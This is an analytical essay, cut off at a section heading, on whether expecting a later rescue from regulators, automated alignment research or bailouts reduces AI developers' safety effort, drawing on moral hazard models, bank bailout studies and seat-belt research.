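# Does the expectation of later rescue reduce safety effort in AI development?

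## How an expected rescue can change effort today

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how much money, computing power and staff time to put into keeping its systems from causing harm, and how long to delay sales for further tests. Together these make up its safety effort. Economists who study insurance have long argued that people take less care when somebody else will cover the loss. The same reasoning extends to a developer that expects a later rescue, meaning a future action that removes or repairs a harm the developer risks now. The rescue might come from a government, from a technology that does not exist yet, or from the developer itself once it is better equipped.

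Three questions are easy to confuse: whether developers make less safety effort because they expect a rescue, whether safety declines as a result, and whether making less effort is unreasonable. Effort can fall without reducing safety if the rescue arrives. A developer that makes less effort may also be acting reasonably, even in some cases where more goes wrong as a result.

### Who is supposed to come to the rescue

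OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked the US Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and warned that technical work inside individual laboratories will not be enough. Here the expected rescuer is the regulator. Lehane also described a second rescuer, automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose, run or judge work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI wants to build AI systems that do this research under human supervision, "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer".

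Later, more capable AI might also help more directly by defending people against other AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). Pachocki added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", so the worry about expected rescue is familiar inside the companies too.

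None of this shows that effort has fallen. Lehane's statement also lists stronger isolation for research systems, wider monitoring, and an alignment test that a model must pass before broad use inside the company. Calls for regulation are weak evidence too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. A developer might say this because it is counting on the regulator, or equally because it would lose the market to a competitor if it slowed down alone.

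### Terms that are easy to confuse

A household on a flood plain might buy full insurance and then stop clearing its drains. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A neighbour might buy no insurance because they expect the government to pay for repairs after a flood. Economists call this charity hazard, which is moral hazard caused by expected government or charitable aid instead of an insurance contract. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the term to firms that stand to lose less because they can hope for a bailout.

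If the town builds a levee, the household may feel safer and turn its basement into a bedroom. This is risk compensation, or riskier behaviour in response to protection. It can offset some or all of the levee's benefit, or even outweigh it. The household may still stack as many sandbags as before, but it now has more to lose in a flood. Crowding out is a fall in one party's safety effort because another party supplies some, as when the household stops stacking sandbags because the town has started to.

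Justified delay can look just like these cases to an outside observer. Suppose that raising the house on stilts costs 10 this year and will cost 4 next year, when better equipment reaches the area. Waiting saves 6. The delay is justified if the expected extra flood damage to the household and its neighbours is less than 6, taking into account the chance that the equipment never arrives.

Alignment research may be one such case. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A developer that expects such a tool next year has some reason not to build every fix by hand today. Whether waiting is justified depends on how its models affect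 people in the meantime, which the experiment did not address.

### A small model of effort

Let a developer choose its safety effort e, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to rule out failure). The system fails with probability 1 − e. Effort costs (k/2)e², so that each further step costs more than the last, and k sets how steeply the cost climbs. A failure costs the developer L unless a rescue comes, which the developer expects to happen with probability r. Its expected total cost is then

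(k/2)e² + (1 − e)(1 − r)L

Raising e slightly adds to the first term at the rate ke and takes away from the second at the rate (1 − r)L. The developer does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

e = (1 − r)L/k

Suppose L = 40 and k = 100. With no prospect of rescue, the developer's optimal effort is 0.40 and the system fails with probability 0.60. If the developer expects a rescue with probability 0.5, its optimal effort halves to 0.20 and the probability of failure rises to 0.80. Because half of those failures are now repaired, the probability of an unrepaired failure falls from 0.60 to 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40, so people are safer despite the lower effort.

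If the developer is wrong and the true probability of rescue is only 0.1, it still chooses 0.20 because it acts on what it believes, and the probability of unrepaired failure rises to 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. A developer that knew the true figure would have chosen 0.36, leaving a probability of about 0.58. The damage in this example comes from false confidence, but a developer that believes the probability of rescue is 0.5 makes the world less safe than it would be without any rescue only if the true probability is below 0.25.

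That reassuring result depends on how careful the developer would have been without rescue. If the loss doubles to L = 80, effort without rescue is 0.80 and the probability of failure is 0.20. Expecting a rescue that really does arrive with probability 0.5 cuts effort to 0.40, and the probability of unrepaired failure rises to 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. The developer's expected cost, counting effort and failure together, still falls from 48 to 32, because it saves more on effort than it loses through the additional failures. If it alone bears those failures and the rescue costs nothing, its choice is hard to call unreasonable, even though safety is lower.

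The model leaves out a lot, most obviously the developer's choice of how capable a system to deploy. Trout makes a corresponding distinction for accidents in general, between care (how cautiously someone drives each mile) and activity (how many miles they drive), and only care varies in this model.

### When the rescue needs earlier work

In the model so far, the rescue is as likely to succeed for a developer that did nothing as for one that worked hard. That is about right for some rescues, such as a government payment that a household receives whether or not it cleaned its drains. But repairing an AI system is more likely to succeed after earlier safety work if the people or machines doing the repair need records, tests and a reasonably trustworthy system to start from.

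So let the rescue succeed with probability r × e. The developer's expected cost becomes

(k/2)e² + (1 − e)(1 − re)L

and the best effort is

e = L(1 + r)/(k + 2rL)

With L = 40, k = 100 and r = 0.5, this gives an effort of 60/140, or about 0.43. That is slightly more than the 0.40 the developer would choose with no rescue, and more than double the 0.20 it chose when the rescue did not depend on its effort. The probability of unrepaired failure falls to about 0.45.

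When a later rescue depends on earlier work, effort both prevents failures and makes the remaining ones easier to repair, which gives the developer a reason to do more. But a likelier repair also makes each failure less harmful, which is still a reason to do less. The prospect of rescue raises effort if the developer's effort without it would be below one half, because many failures would then be left to repair. Above one half, it lowers effort. With L = 80, for example, effort falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, this kind of rescue weakens effort much less than one that replaces earlier work.

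Much of the later argument about AI depends on which kind of rescue developers expect. The experiment by Chen and colleagues appears to involve the dependent kind, because its agents worked on faults for which someone had already built public benchmarks, whose scores could show whether a fix had worked. Pachocki's defensive systems also have to be aligned before anyone can rely on them. A developer that doesn't see this dependence may choose an effort level of 0.20, as if the rescue were unconditional. The rescue will then succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the probability of unrepaired failure will be 0.72, as in the unhappy case above.

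### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

A government that wants to avoid this effect can announce that no rescue will come, but the developer will still consider what the government will want to do after a failure. If the developer believed the announcement, r would drop to zero in the model and effort would recover.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses a flood plain to illustrate the problem. Suppose that society would be best off if nobody built there, but that once houses stand on the plain, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If people were sure that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they expect the government to protect their houses anyway, so they build there, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Economists call a policy like refusing to build levees time-inconsistent, because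 the government will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

A general argument about two periods underlies the example. In the second period, the policymaker picks the best policy available, taking as given whatever people did in the first. This reasoning ignores the fact that people in the first period were already acting on their forecast of the second. A plan that took their forecasts into account would usually lead to a different policy, unless people's early decisions did not respond to the expected policy or made no difference to the outcome. The policies differ because nothing makes a later policymaker take into account the effect that expectations had on earlier decisions. Kydland and Prescott stress that shortsightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every step.

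The case for binding rules is that people may not believe a promise alone. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that the public learns from how policymakers have behaved in the past, and may discount a promise that there will be no bailout this time. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing a bailout to a critical sector, or relief to the victims of a major disaster. If hospitals and payment systems come to run on a few companies' models, the developers of those models could reasonably see some chance of rescue even if the law ruled it out. A developer's promises about its own conduct have the same problem. A pledge to stop when the risk becomes unacceptable is easy to make early on, but the developer may want to abandon it once the product is finished and a rival is close behind.

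### Losses that fall on other people

So far we have assumed that the developer pays the whole cost of a failure, but often it would not. Suppose that a failure does harm worth 80 and the developer has assets of only 40. A court can order it to pay 80 but will collect only 40. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay for all the harm it could cause. Liability does not deter such a company from causing the harm it could not pay for. In the model, the developer's L is 40, and it chooses an effort of 0.40 if it expects no rescue. An effort of 0.80 would minimise the cost to everybody. Expecting a rescue with probability 0.5 would lower the developer's effort to 0.20, but its limited assets already account for the drop from 0.80 to 0.40.

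The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to a cause other than poverty, which is that some harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many of these fall on third parties. It gives the example of a system that lets users create sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

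Customer demand, by contrast, can increase safety effort. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to firms that build products on it. Those firms bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for safer AI, and the developer invests in safety to earn the higher fee. Competition among the firms generally raises that investment. But the incentive depends on the costs these firms bear, so it does little to protect outsiders whose losses are not among those costs.

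A failure can also cost a company more than its current assets. Trout discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who observed that the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. In their model, firms take more care than is efficient when accident costs are the main threat to their survival, but less care than limited assets alone would predict when the main threat is poor profits. A young company quickly spending its investors' money to stay in a race looks more like a firm threatened by poor profits.

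### What would count as evidence

A developer may make little safety effort because it expects a rescue, but also because it can pass losses to outsiders, is racing competitors, or underestimates the danger. To isolate the effect of expecting a rescue, a researcher has to find a case in which beliefs about rescue vary while the other factors stay fixed. Research on flood insurance shows how much this matters, because researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same survey.

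Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021), in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, used answers from 548 households near the US Gulf Coast. In a simple comparison that controlled for factors such as income and flood zone, households that expected government grants for home repairs were about 8 percentage points more likely to hold flood insurance. Families that have lived through storms may well have learned both that aid arrives and that insurance is worth having, so this difference may not mean that expected aid makes people more careful.

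The researchers therefore looked for factors that should affect insurance only by changing whether a household expected aid. They used past federal aid per head in the household's county and the number of the state's senators and representatives on the congressional subcommittees that oversee such aid. They also dropped households that might have received aid themselves, because recipients have to buy insurance. When they used only the variation in belief that these factors predicted, the sign flipped, and expecting aid lowered the probability of holding a policy by about 33 percentage points.

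The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 57 points, and no test can prove that local aid history affects insurance only through belief. Counties receive aid because they flooded, and a nearby flood may frighten people into buying insurance, which would hide part of the effect. Earlier studies that Landry and colleagues review found far smaller responses, including a 3 percent fall in average coverage after years in which an area received aid.

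In *An experimental study of charity hazard*, Robinson, Botzen and Zhou (2021) directly varied people's expectations of government help. They gave 200 students in Amsterdam experimental money and a series of choices about flood insurance, and randomly assigned what each student read about government compensation. Some could expect none. Others read that the state would certainly cover half of an uninsured loss, or that there was a 1 in 2 chance it would cover everything. Each of these two messages reduced the probability of buying insurance by about 10 percentage points. In another version, two political commentators disagreed about whether full compensation would come, and students couldn't tell which one to trust. This reduced the probability by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

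That last result is relevant to AI because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that automated research will succeed or that a legislature will act in time. A vague hope of rescue may reduce effort less than a firm promise does. However, the stakes were small, and the subjects were students, who may respond to ambiguity differently from company leaders who are confident that the technology will work.

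Buying insurance also differs from safety effort, because a policy pays for damage without preventing it. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Safety effort in the model above is self-protection. Landry and colleagues review studies of physical precautions, and the results are mixed. In New York, homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their houses. In Germany, some tenants who expected relief did less to protect against floods, while homeowners who expected it did more.

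The effect of an expected rescue is harder to isolate among AI developers, because news that changes their belief in a rescue usually changes something else too. A bill that makes future regulation more likely may also bring fines, which raise L. A better automated researcher makes a later repair more plausible, but it also makes safety work easier today, which lowers k. Both side effects push effort up. A developer's safety spending could therefore stay the same after such news even if the prospect of rescue alone would have reduced it.

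## Banks that expect to be bailed out

Economists have studied expected rescue more closely in banking than in almost any other industry. Governments and industry funds have rescued many banks, and supervisors keep detailed records of the risks banks take, so researchers can check whether banks behave differently when rescue is more likely. Most of the studies below find that they take more risk. The main exception is a comparison of 30 countries, which found that the competitors of protected banks took more risk, but not the protected banks themselves.

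### Cheap borrowing and inattentive creditors

A bank lends out money that it has mostly borrowed, either from depositors or from investors who buy its bonds. These creditors may lose part of their money if the bank fails, so they ask for extra interest. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing in the coming year, and its creditors would then lose 40 percent of what they lent. Their expected loss is 2 percent, so they will want about 2 percentage points of extra interest. If they believe that the government would rescue the bank with probability 0.75 and repay them in full, they will settle for 0.5. In symbols, the extra interest is roughly

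d(1 − r)h

where d is the probability that the bank gets into trouble, r is the probability of rescue, as before, and h is the share of their money that creditors lose if no rescue comes.

*Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) uses the term "implicit guarantee" for cases where the market expects a government to save a bank even though the government has made no explicit commitment to do so.

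Creditors who expect a rescue also react less when the bank becomes riskier. If the chance of failure rises from 5 to 10 percent, creditors without a guarantee will want another 2 points of interest, but those who expect a rescue will want only another 0.5. The bank then pays a quarter of the usual extra interest for taking more risk. Its creditors also have less reason to find out what it is doing. Spending 1 percent of their loan on checking is worthwhile if it could reveal an extra loss of 2 percent, but not if it could reveal only 0.5 percent.

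Economists call this pressure from creditors market discipline. Hett and Schmidt tracked it through the 2008 financial crisis by examining how the link between the values of a firm's debt and its shares varied with the firm's risk. Market discipline weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed. Hett and Schmidt found no comparable change at companies outside finance, which makes general market panic a less likely explanation.

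### How a guarantee could make a bank more careful

A guarantee can also make a bank more cautious, because it gives the owners more future profit to lose if the bank fails. It raises that profit by making borrowing cheaper, and it makes the owners more likely to collect it by improving the bank's chance of survival. German experience suggests that guarantees do make future profits more valuable. When regulators removed the state guarantee from the Landesbanken, a group of large regional public banks, their credit ratings deteriorated and their future profits lost value, according to the economist Hainz.

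Whether this makes the bank more careful depends on the terms of the rescue. Suppose a bank's future is worth 100 to its owners. Without a guarantee, each additional percentage point of failure risk costs them 1. If the government rescues half of all failing banks and leaves the owners in place, and this raises the value of the bank's future to 130, the same additional risk costs them 0.01 × 0.5 × 130 = 0.65, so they have less reason to be careful. The bank's future would have to double in value, to 200, for them to have as much reason to be careful as they did without the guarantee.

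Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, showed that a guarantee can instead make banks more careful. In their model, a central bank commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as after a shock to the whole economy. To adapt the numbers above, suppose that the central bank rescues banks that fail because of a recession but never a bank that has ruined itself in good times. The bank's future is still worth 130, because it can expect to survive recessions. But an additional percentage point of self-inflicted risk now costs its owners the full 1.3, more than it would without any guarantee.

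Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014) argue in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* that the prospect of rescue can also encourage prudence by limiting contagion. A prudent bank may still collapse because other banks have collapsed, which makes prudence less worthwhile. A rescue that stops failures from spreading makes prudence more worthwhile. In their model, this effect matters most when the danger of contagion is high and rescued banks gain little from the rescue itself. They suggest that governments may do better to make rescues less profitable for banks than to make rescues harder to arrange.

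Moral hazard should therefore outweigh the effect of a more valuable future when governments rescue banks whatever the cause of their trouble, or when the owners have little future profit to lose. The reverse is more likely when the rescuer can tell bad luck from bad conduct and is willing to let careless banks fail. That willingness is again subject to time inconsistency, since a government may want to save a large bank however it got into trouble.

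### What German banks did when rescue was likelier

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used data on German banks from 1995 to 2006 to test whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. Comparing rescued banks with other banks would reveal little about the effect of expectations, because only banks in trouble are rescued. Dam and Koetter instead used the troubled banks to estimate what made a rescue more likely, then applied those estimates to all 3,517 banks, including healthy ones. Some of the factors came from regional politics and had no obvious connection with how a bank ran its business. An earlier version of the study, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), reports that rescues were rarer around state elections and more common in states that had recently rescued a larger share of their troubled banks.

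Banks with a stronger expectation of rescue were more likely to get into serious trouble. In the earlier version of the paper, the estimated chance of rescue was about 38 percent for a bank one standard deviation below the average and 89 percent for a bank one standard deviation above it. In the published version, an increase of two standard deviations in the expectation of rescue raised the probability of serious trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. The rescue money came from banking associations' insurance funds, not the government, so this is ordinary moral hazard rather than charity hazard.

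Dam and Koetter counted a bank as being in trouble if it received new capital or had to merge with a healthier bank. This definition could bias the result, because an association that tends to rescue banks might step in early, and its members would then appear to get into trouble more often even if they took no more risk. But other measures that do not depend on the association's decision, such as the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay, also worsened as the chance of rescue rose. Core capital ratios, however, showed no clear effect.

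Dam and Koetter also checked whether supervisors could weaken the effect. Warnings made no clear difference to the link between expected rescue and trouble. Actions aimed at managers, such as limiting their responsibilities or rejecting an appointment, weakened the link and lowered the probability of trouble by about 0.6 percentage points on average. Fines had a smaller and less certain effect on trouble. However, they reduced moral hazard on most of the other measures of risk, whereas actions against managers did not.

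### What happened when a guarantee ended

Until 2001, the savings banks owned by German local governments had a public guarantee so complete that they could not technically become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition, and a European legal case ended in July 2001 with a decision to remove the guarantee. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, used the decision as a natural experiment. Because no banking crisis had prompted it, they could separate the effect of losing the guarantee from the effect of the panic that usually surrounds such changes.

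They combined the accounts of 452 savings banks with those of about 88,000 business customers from 1996 to 2006. They measured each customer's risk with a score based on five ratios from its accounts, with a higher score meaning a lower risk of bankruptcy. After the decision, the average score rose by 7.7 percent and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. The remaining customers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest, even though they were safer. Scores improved more among new customers than among existing ones, which suggests that the banks had become more selective about whom they lent to.

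Several details support the view that the guarantee was responsible. Germany went into recession in 2002, so the quality of borrowers should have fallen. The savings banks that had taken the most risk before 2001 changed the most, although unusually risky banks might have moved back towards the average anyway. A measure of distance from insolvency improved at the savings banks but worsened at 877 other German banks that had never had this guarantee. The extra yield investors required on savings banks' bonds over risk-free debt also rose from 45 to 51 basis points around the announcement, with no significant change for other banks' bonds.

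The timing makes the study especially useful for separating the effect of expecting a rescue from that of the rescue itself. The guarantee continued to cover most new debts until July 2005, provided they fell due by the end of 2015. But the banks had already become more careful between 2001 and 2003, when the main change was in the support they could expect later.

The study is better evidence that the guarantee had made the savings banks less careful than that removing it made the whole banking system safer. Other banks lent more as the savings banks held back, and some of the riskiest borrowers may have moved to them.

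### American banks that won approval but took no money

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions through its Capital Purchase Program. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) tracked listed banks' applications to the program. Of the 521 banks in their sample, 416 applied and 329 were approved. They excluded 17 of the largest institutions, partly because regulators had reportedly pressed some of them to take part.

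After the program began, approved banks became more willing than rejected ones to grant risky mortgages. Their approval rate for applicants seeking to borrow an above-average multiple of their income rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to rejected banks. They did not lend noticeably more overall, but they moved their investments from government bonds towards riskier securities. Relative to rejected banks, their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4 percent even though their ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6 percent, because the extra risk in their portfolios outweighed the new capital.

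This shift did not show up in the regulatory ratios. Under the rules of the time, a bank needed the same capital for a mortgage to a risky borrower as for one to a safe borrower. It could therefore replace safe mortgages with risky ones, earn more interest and still look well capitalised.

Duchin and Sosyura found a similar increase in risk among the 51 approved banks that declined the investment. These banks had received only a signal that the government considered them worth saving, so they are the best evidence in the study that the expectation of rescue, and not just the money, changed banks' behaviour. However, 51 banks is a small group, and each had its own reasons for declining.

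The government did not choose banks at random, and it might have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura therefore used a method similar to the one in the flood insurance study by Landry and colleagues. They predicted approval from a bank's local connections to politicians on the finance committees of the House of Representatives, and the results were much the same. However, rejected banks had learned that rescue was less likely than they might have hoped, and the share of risky mortgages in their new lending fell. The reported effects measure the difference between approved and rejected banks, so they probably overstate the effect of approval alone.

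Moral hazard should be strongest at banks with little capital, whose owners have less to lose. The crisis created these conditions, and the shift towards risky mortgages was larger among such banks. Esade's *Risky business* summarises a later study by Del Viva and colleagues, which covered 1980 to 2014 and also concluded that bailouts encourage rescued banks to take risks. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to one crisis.

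### The competitors of protected banks

A bailout guarantee can lead banks that don't have one to take more risk. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model in *Banks without Parachutes*, a protected bank expands and competes harder for deposits. This lowers other banks' margins, so they have less future profit to lose if they fail.

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel looked for this effect in 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries. They first estimated each bank's chance of rescue, mainly by converting the rating agency Fitch's grades for likely outside support into probabilities. As a check, they also compared two other Fitch ratings, one for the bank's overall risk of default and one for its risk without outside help. If the ratings implied a default risk of 2.09 percent without outside help but 0.14 percent overall, the chance of rescue would be 1 − 0.14/2.09, or about 93 percent.

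For each bank, they then added up its competitors' market shares, weighting each by that competitor's chance of rescue. When this figure was 10 percentage points higher, problem loans as a share of assets were 0.56 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 2.82 percent. The difference fell to about 0.42 points after they allowed for differences between types of bank, such as savings and commercial banks. Interest margins were also lower where competitors had more protection, as the theory predicts.

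Among the protected banks, publicly owned ones had more problem loans, but private banks with a better chance of rescue were safer than other private banks on every measure in the study. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that the guarantee made these private banks more careful on balance because private owners care more about protecting future profits.

Public ownership cannot explain all of the moral hazard found elsewhere, though. In Germany, Dam and Koetter found a slightly larger effect after excluding publicly owned savings banks, and all the American banks in Duchin and Sosyura's sample had private shareholders. The comparison across countries also has a weaker design because it covers only one year, so it cannot show how a bank behaves as its chance of rescue changes. Private banks that Fitch expected governments to rescue may have been safer for other reasons, such as better management.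 Studies that track changes in the prospect of rescue, or isolate differences caused by politics, give better evidence about cause and effect, and their results point to moral hazard. But a guarantee may still make some banks more careful, especially profitable banks outside a crisis.

### Making it believable that creditors will lose

After 2008, governments tried to lower the expected chance of rescue by making it easier to let a large bank fail. The main tool is bail-in, in which the authorities impose losses on a failing bank's owners and creditors instead of using public money. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 of deposits, 14 of bonds and 6 of shareholders' money. If it loses 10, its shareholders lose their 6 and its bondholders lose the other 4. The authorities can then turn 6 of the remaining 10 in bonds into new shares. The depositors lose nothing, and the bank can open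 the next day with new owners.

This works only if the bank has enough loss-absorbing debt, so regulators require the largest banks to issue it. Investors buy this debt knowing that they may have to bear losses. Banks also prepare resolution plans, which describe how the authorities could take control and keep essential services such as payments running while they restructure or close the rest of the bank. These measures address time inconsistency by reducing the damage that refusing a rescue would do, which makes a promise not to rescue the bank easier to believe.

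The prices of bank debt suggest that investors did change their minds. Large banks held more capital after the crisis, which should have made their borrowing cheaper. Instead, the extra interest they paid was much higher than before, as Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) pointed out in an early presentation of *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*. In the formula above, this could happen if d fell but investors came to think rescue was less likely, or to expect larger losses without it.

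Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimate that, after allowing for insolvency risk, the largest US banks' cost of borrowing from professional investors rose by roughly 170 percent. They conclude that the expected probability of a government bailout fell significantly. As an illustration, the simple formula would give an increase of this size if the probability fell from 0.70 to 0.19 and nothing else changed. Their own estimates come from a fuller model.

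The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, was more guarded in its 2021 evaluation of the reforms. It concluded that they had made large banks more resilient and easier to wind down, and that signs of moral hazard had lessened, but that obstacles to winding down a failing bank remained. Duffie noted in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* that governments had yet to show they would use their new powers when a large bank was close to failure.

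The bank rescues of March 2023 spared some creditors and investors but not others. US authorities protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000, but let the shareholders lose their investment. A week later, Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, with public guarantees and emergency loans. They wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, but its shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. Normally, shareholders would lose everything before bondholders took losses. The Swiss authorities had also prepared a bail-in of the bank's other loss-absorbing bonds but chose not to carry it out.

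Some investors therefore learned that they could lose everything, while governments protected large depositors beyond what the law guaranteed. Berndt and her colleagues used data that end in 2022, according to the Australian National University, so their estimates do not show how investors interpreted these rescues.

### From banks to AI developers

When a bank's creditors lose money, a government can repair the harm completely by paying them. If a failure of an AI system kills people, a government could save the developer from bankruptcy but could not undo the harm. A financial bailout can therefore reduce safety even when it arrives as expected. In the first section's example with L = 40, a rescue that came with probability 0.5 halved the developer's effort but still left people safer. If the rescue covers only the developer's losses, the probability of unrepaired failure instead rises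 from 0.60 to 0.80.

The effect on borrowing applies less easily to AI developers. A developer that raises most of its money from shareholders has few creditors who could stop monitoring it, and a rescue need not protect the shareholders. Creditors would matter more if governments guaranteed the debt that pays for data centres, as in the "backstop" that an OpenAI executive suggested in 2025 and then withdrew. The effect on competitors could also occur in AI. If lenders thought that a government would save one developer but not another, the protected company could borrow more cheaply and cut its prices, leaving its rival with less money for safety work.

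Any of these effects would be much harder to measure in AI. German supervisors recorded which of several thousand banks got into trouble, whereas there are only a few frontier AI developers and no agreed measure of how much risk each one takes. Even in banking, the shift that Duchin and Sosyura found did not show up in the official ratios. A developer that expected a rescue could likewise keep passing the required safety tests while taking more risk in areas the tests do not cover.

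A rescue that made developers more careful would also be difficult to design. Under the policy that Levy Yeyati and Cordella studied, the rescuer has to distinguish misfortune from recklessness. Everyone can at least see a recession, but after an AI failure, a government might struggle to establish whether the developer could have foreseen it. Developers also have little history to learn from, whereas German banks could see how often their state had rescued others. Developers' hopes of rescue may therefore be vaguer than banks' hopes, which could weaken the effect, as vagueness seemed to do in the experiment by Robinson and colleagues.

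## Seat belts, racing drivers and AI capability

A developer can respond to better protection by deploying a more capable system, without cutting its safety staff. Much of the evidence about this kind of risk compensation comes from driving. Like an expected rescue, a seat belt helps only after something has gone wrong. Ordinary drivers seem to offset little of the protection they get from seat belts by driving less carefully, while racing drivers offset more of the protection they have.

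### Peltzman's claim

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit several safety devices. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windshields that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). According to the abstract, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, offsetting effects were "virtually complete" and regulation had not reduced highway deaths.

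Peltzman described the method in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. A research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate, but found no benefit. Trends over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had also led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Cross-sectional comparisons did not show this pattern.

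Peltzman's explanation was that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. LibreTexts illustrates this with a simple model in which p is the risk of an accident, S is the safety of the car, and a driver who accepts risk p can drive with intensity S × p. A driver who maximizes (1 − p) × S × p chooses p = 0.5, whatever the value of S. If the car becomes twice as safe, this driver drives twice as intensively and runs the same risk. The 50 percent risk is unrealistic, and drivers with other preferences would offset only part of the improvement.

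Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour and his conclusion about deaths. Robertson objected to broad death rates that mixed different kinds of vehicle. When Robertson corrected for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, Peltzman's own model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

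Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" that an undergraduate should have to redo, but he stood by the basic theory. In Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, the economist Randall Kroszner concludes that seat belts saved lives, although more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, argues on Econlib that the theory predicts some offset, but not necessarily a complete one. He also told Peltzman at the time that being able to drive more intensively is a benefit because it saves time. A driver who uses a safer car to get home sooner may therefore be acting reasonably even if no fewer drivers die, but the pedestrians that driver endangers don't share the benefit.

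### What seat-belt laws did

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had a better test, because US states adopted seat-belt laws at different times. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav combined data on belt use and road deaths from 1983 to 1997, and separated deaths inside cars from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise with belt use.

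After accounting for lasting differences between states, Cohen and Einav found that higher seat belt use was associated with fewer deaths both inside and outside cars. Without that adjustment, higher use was associated with more deaths in both groups. This seemed to support Peltzman, but people may wear belts because their roads are dangerous.

They then used only the variation in belt use that the laws predicted, much as Landry and colleagues did with beliefs about flood aid. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for laws that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for another offence. Using this method, they estimated that a 10 percent increase in belt use lowered deaths inside cars by about 1.3 percent and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

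Cohen and Einav calculated that raising national seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The federal government had estimated 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from use on the road, rather than to risk compensation.

Their estimates are not precise enough to rule out some compensation. However, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and only about 5,000 outside them, so careless driving would have to increase deaths outside cars greatly to cancel the benefit. Even at the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, the additional deaths outside cars would offset about a fifth of the lives saved inside them in one version of the model and about two fifths in the other. The number of lives saved inside cars already accounts for any extra crashes.

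One result fits less well. When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws and left out belt use, states that began with the stricter kind of law had roughly 9 percent more deaths among people outside cars. The result disappeared in another version of the calculation, and they could not explain it.

Anderson and colleagues later reproduced the original estimates in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, then added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. Their updated estimate is 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths inside cars under the stricter laws, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. The evidence that these laws save lives is now much stronger than Peltzman's evidence that the earlier rules did not.

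### Why racing drivers respond more

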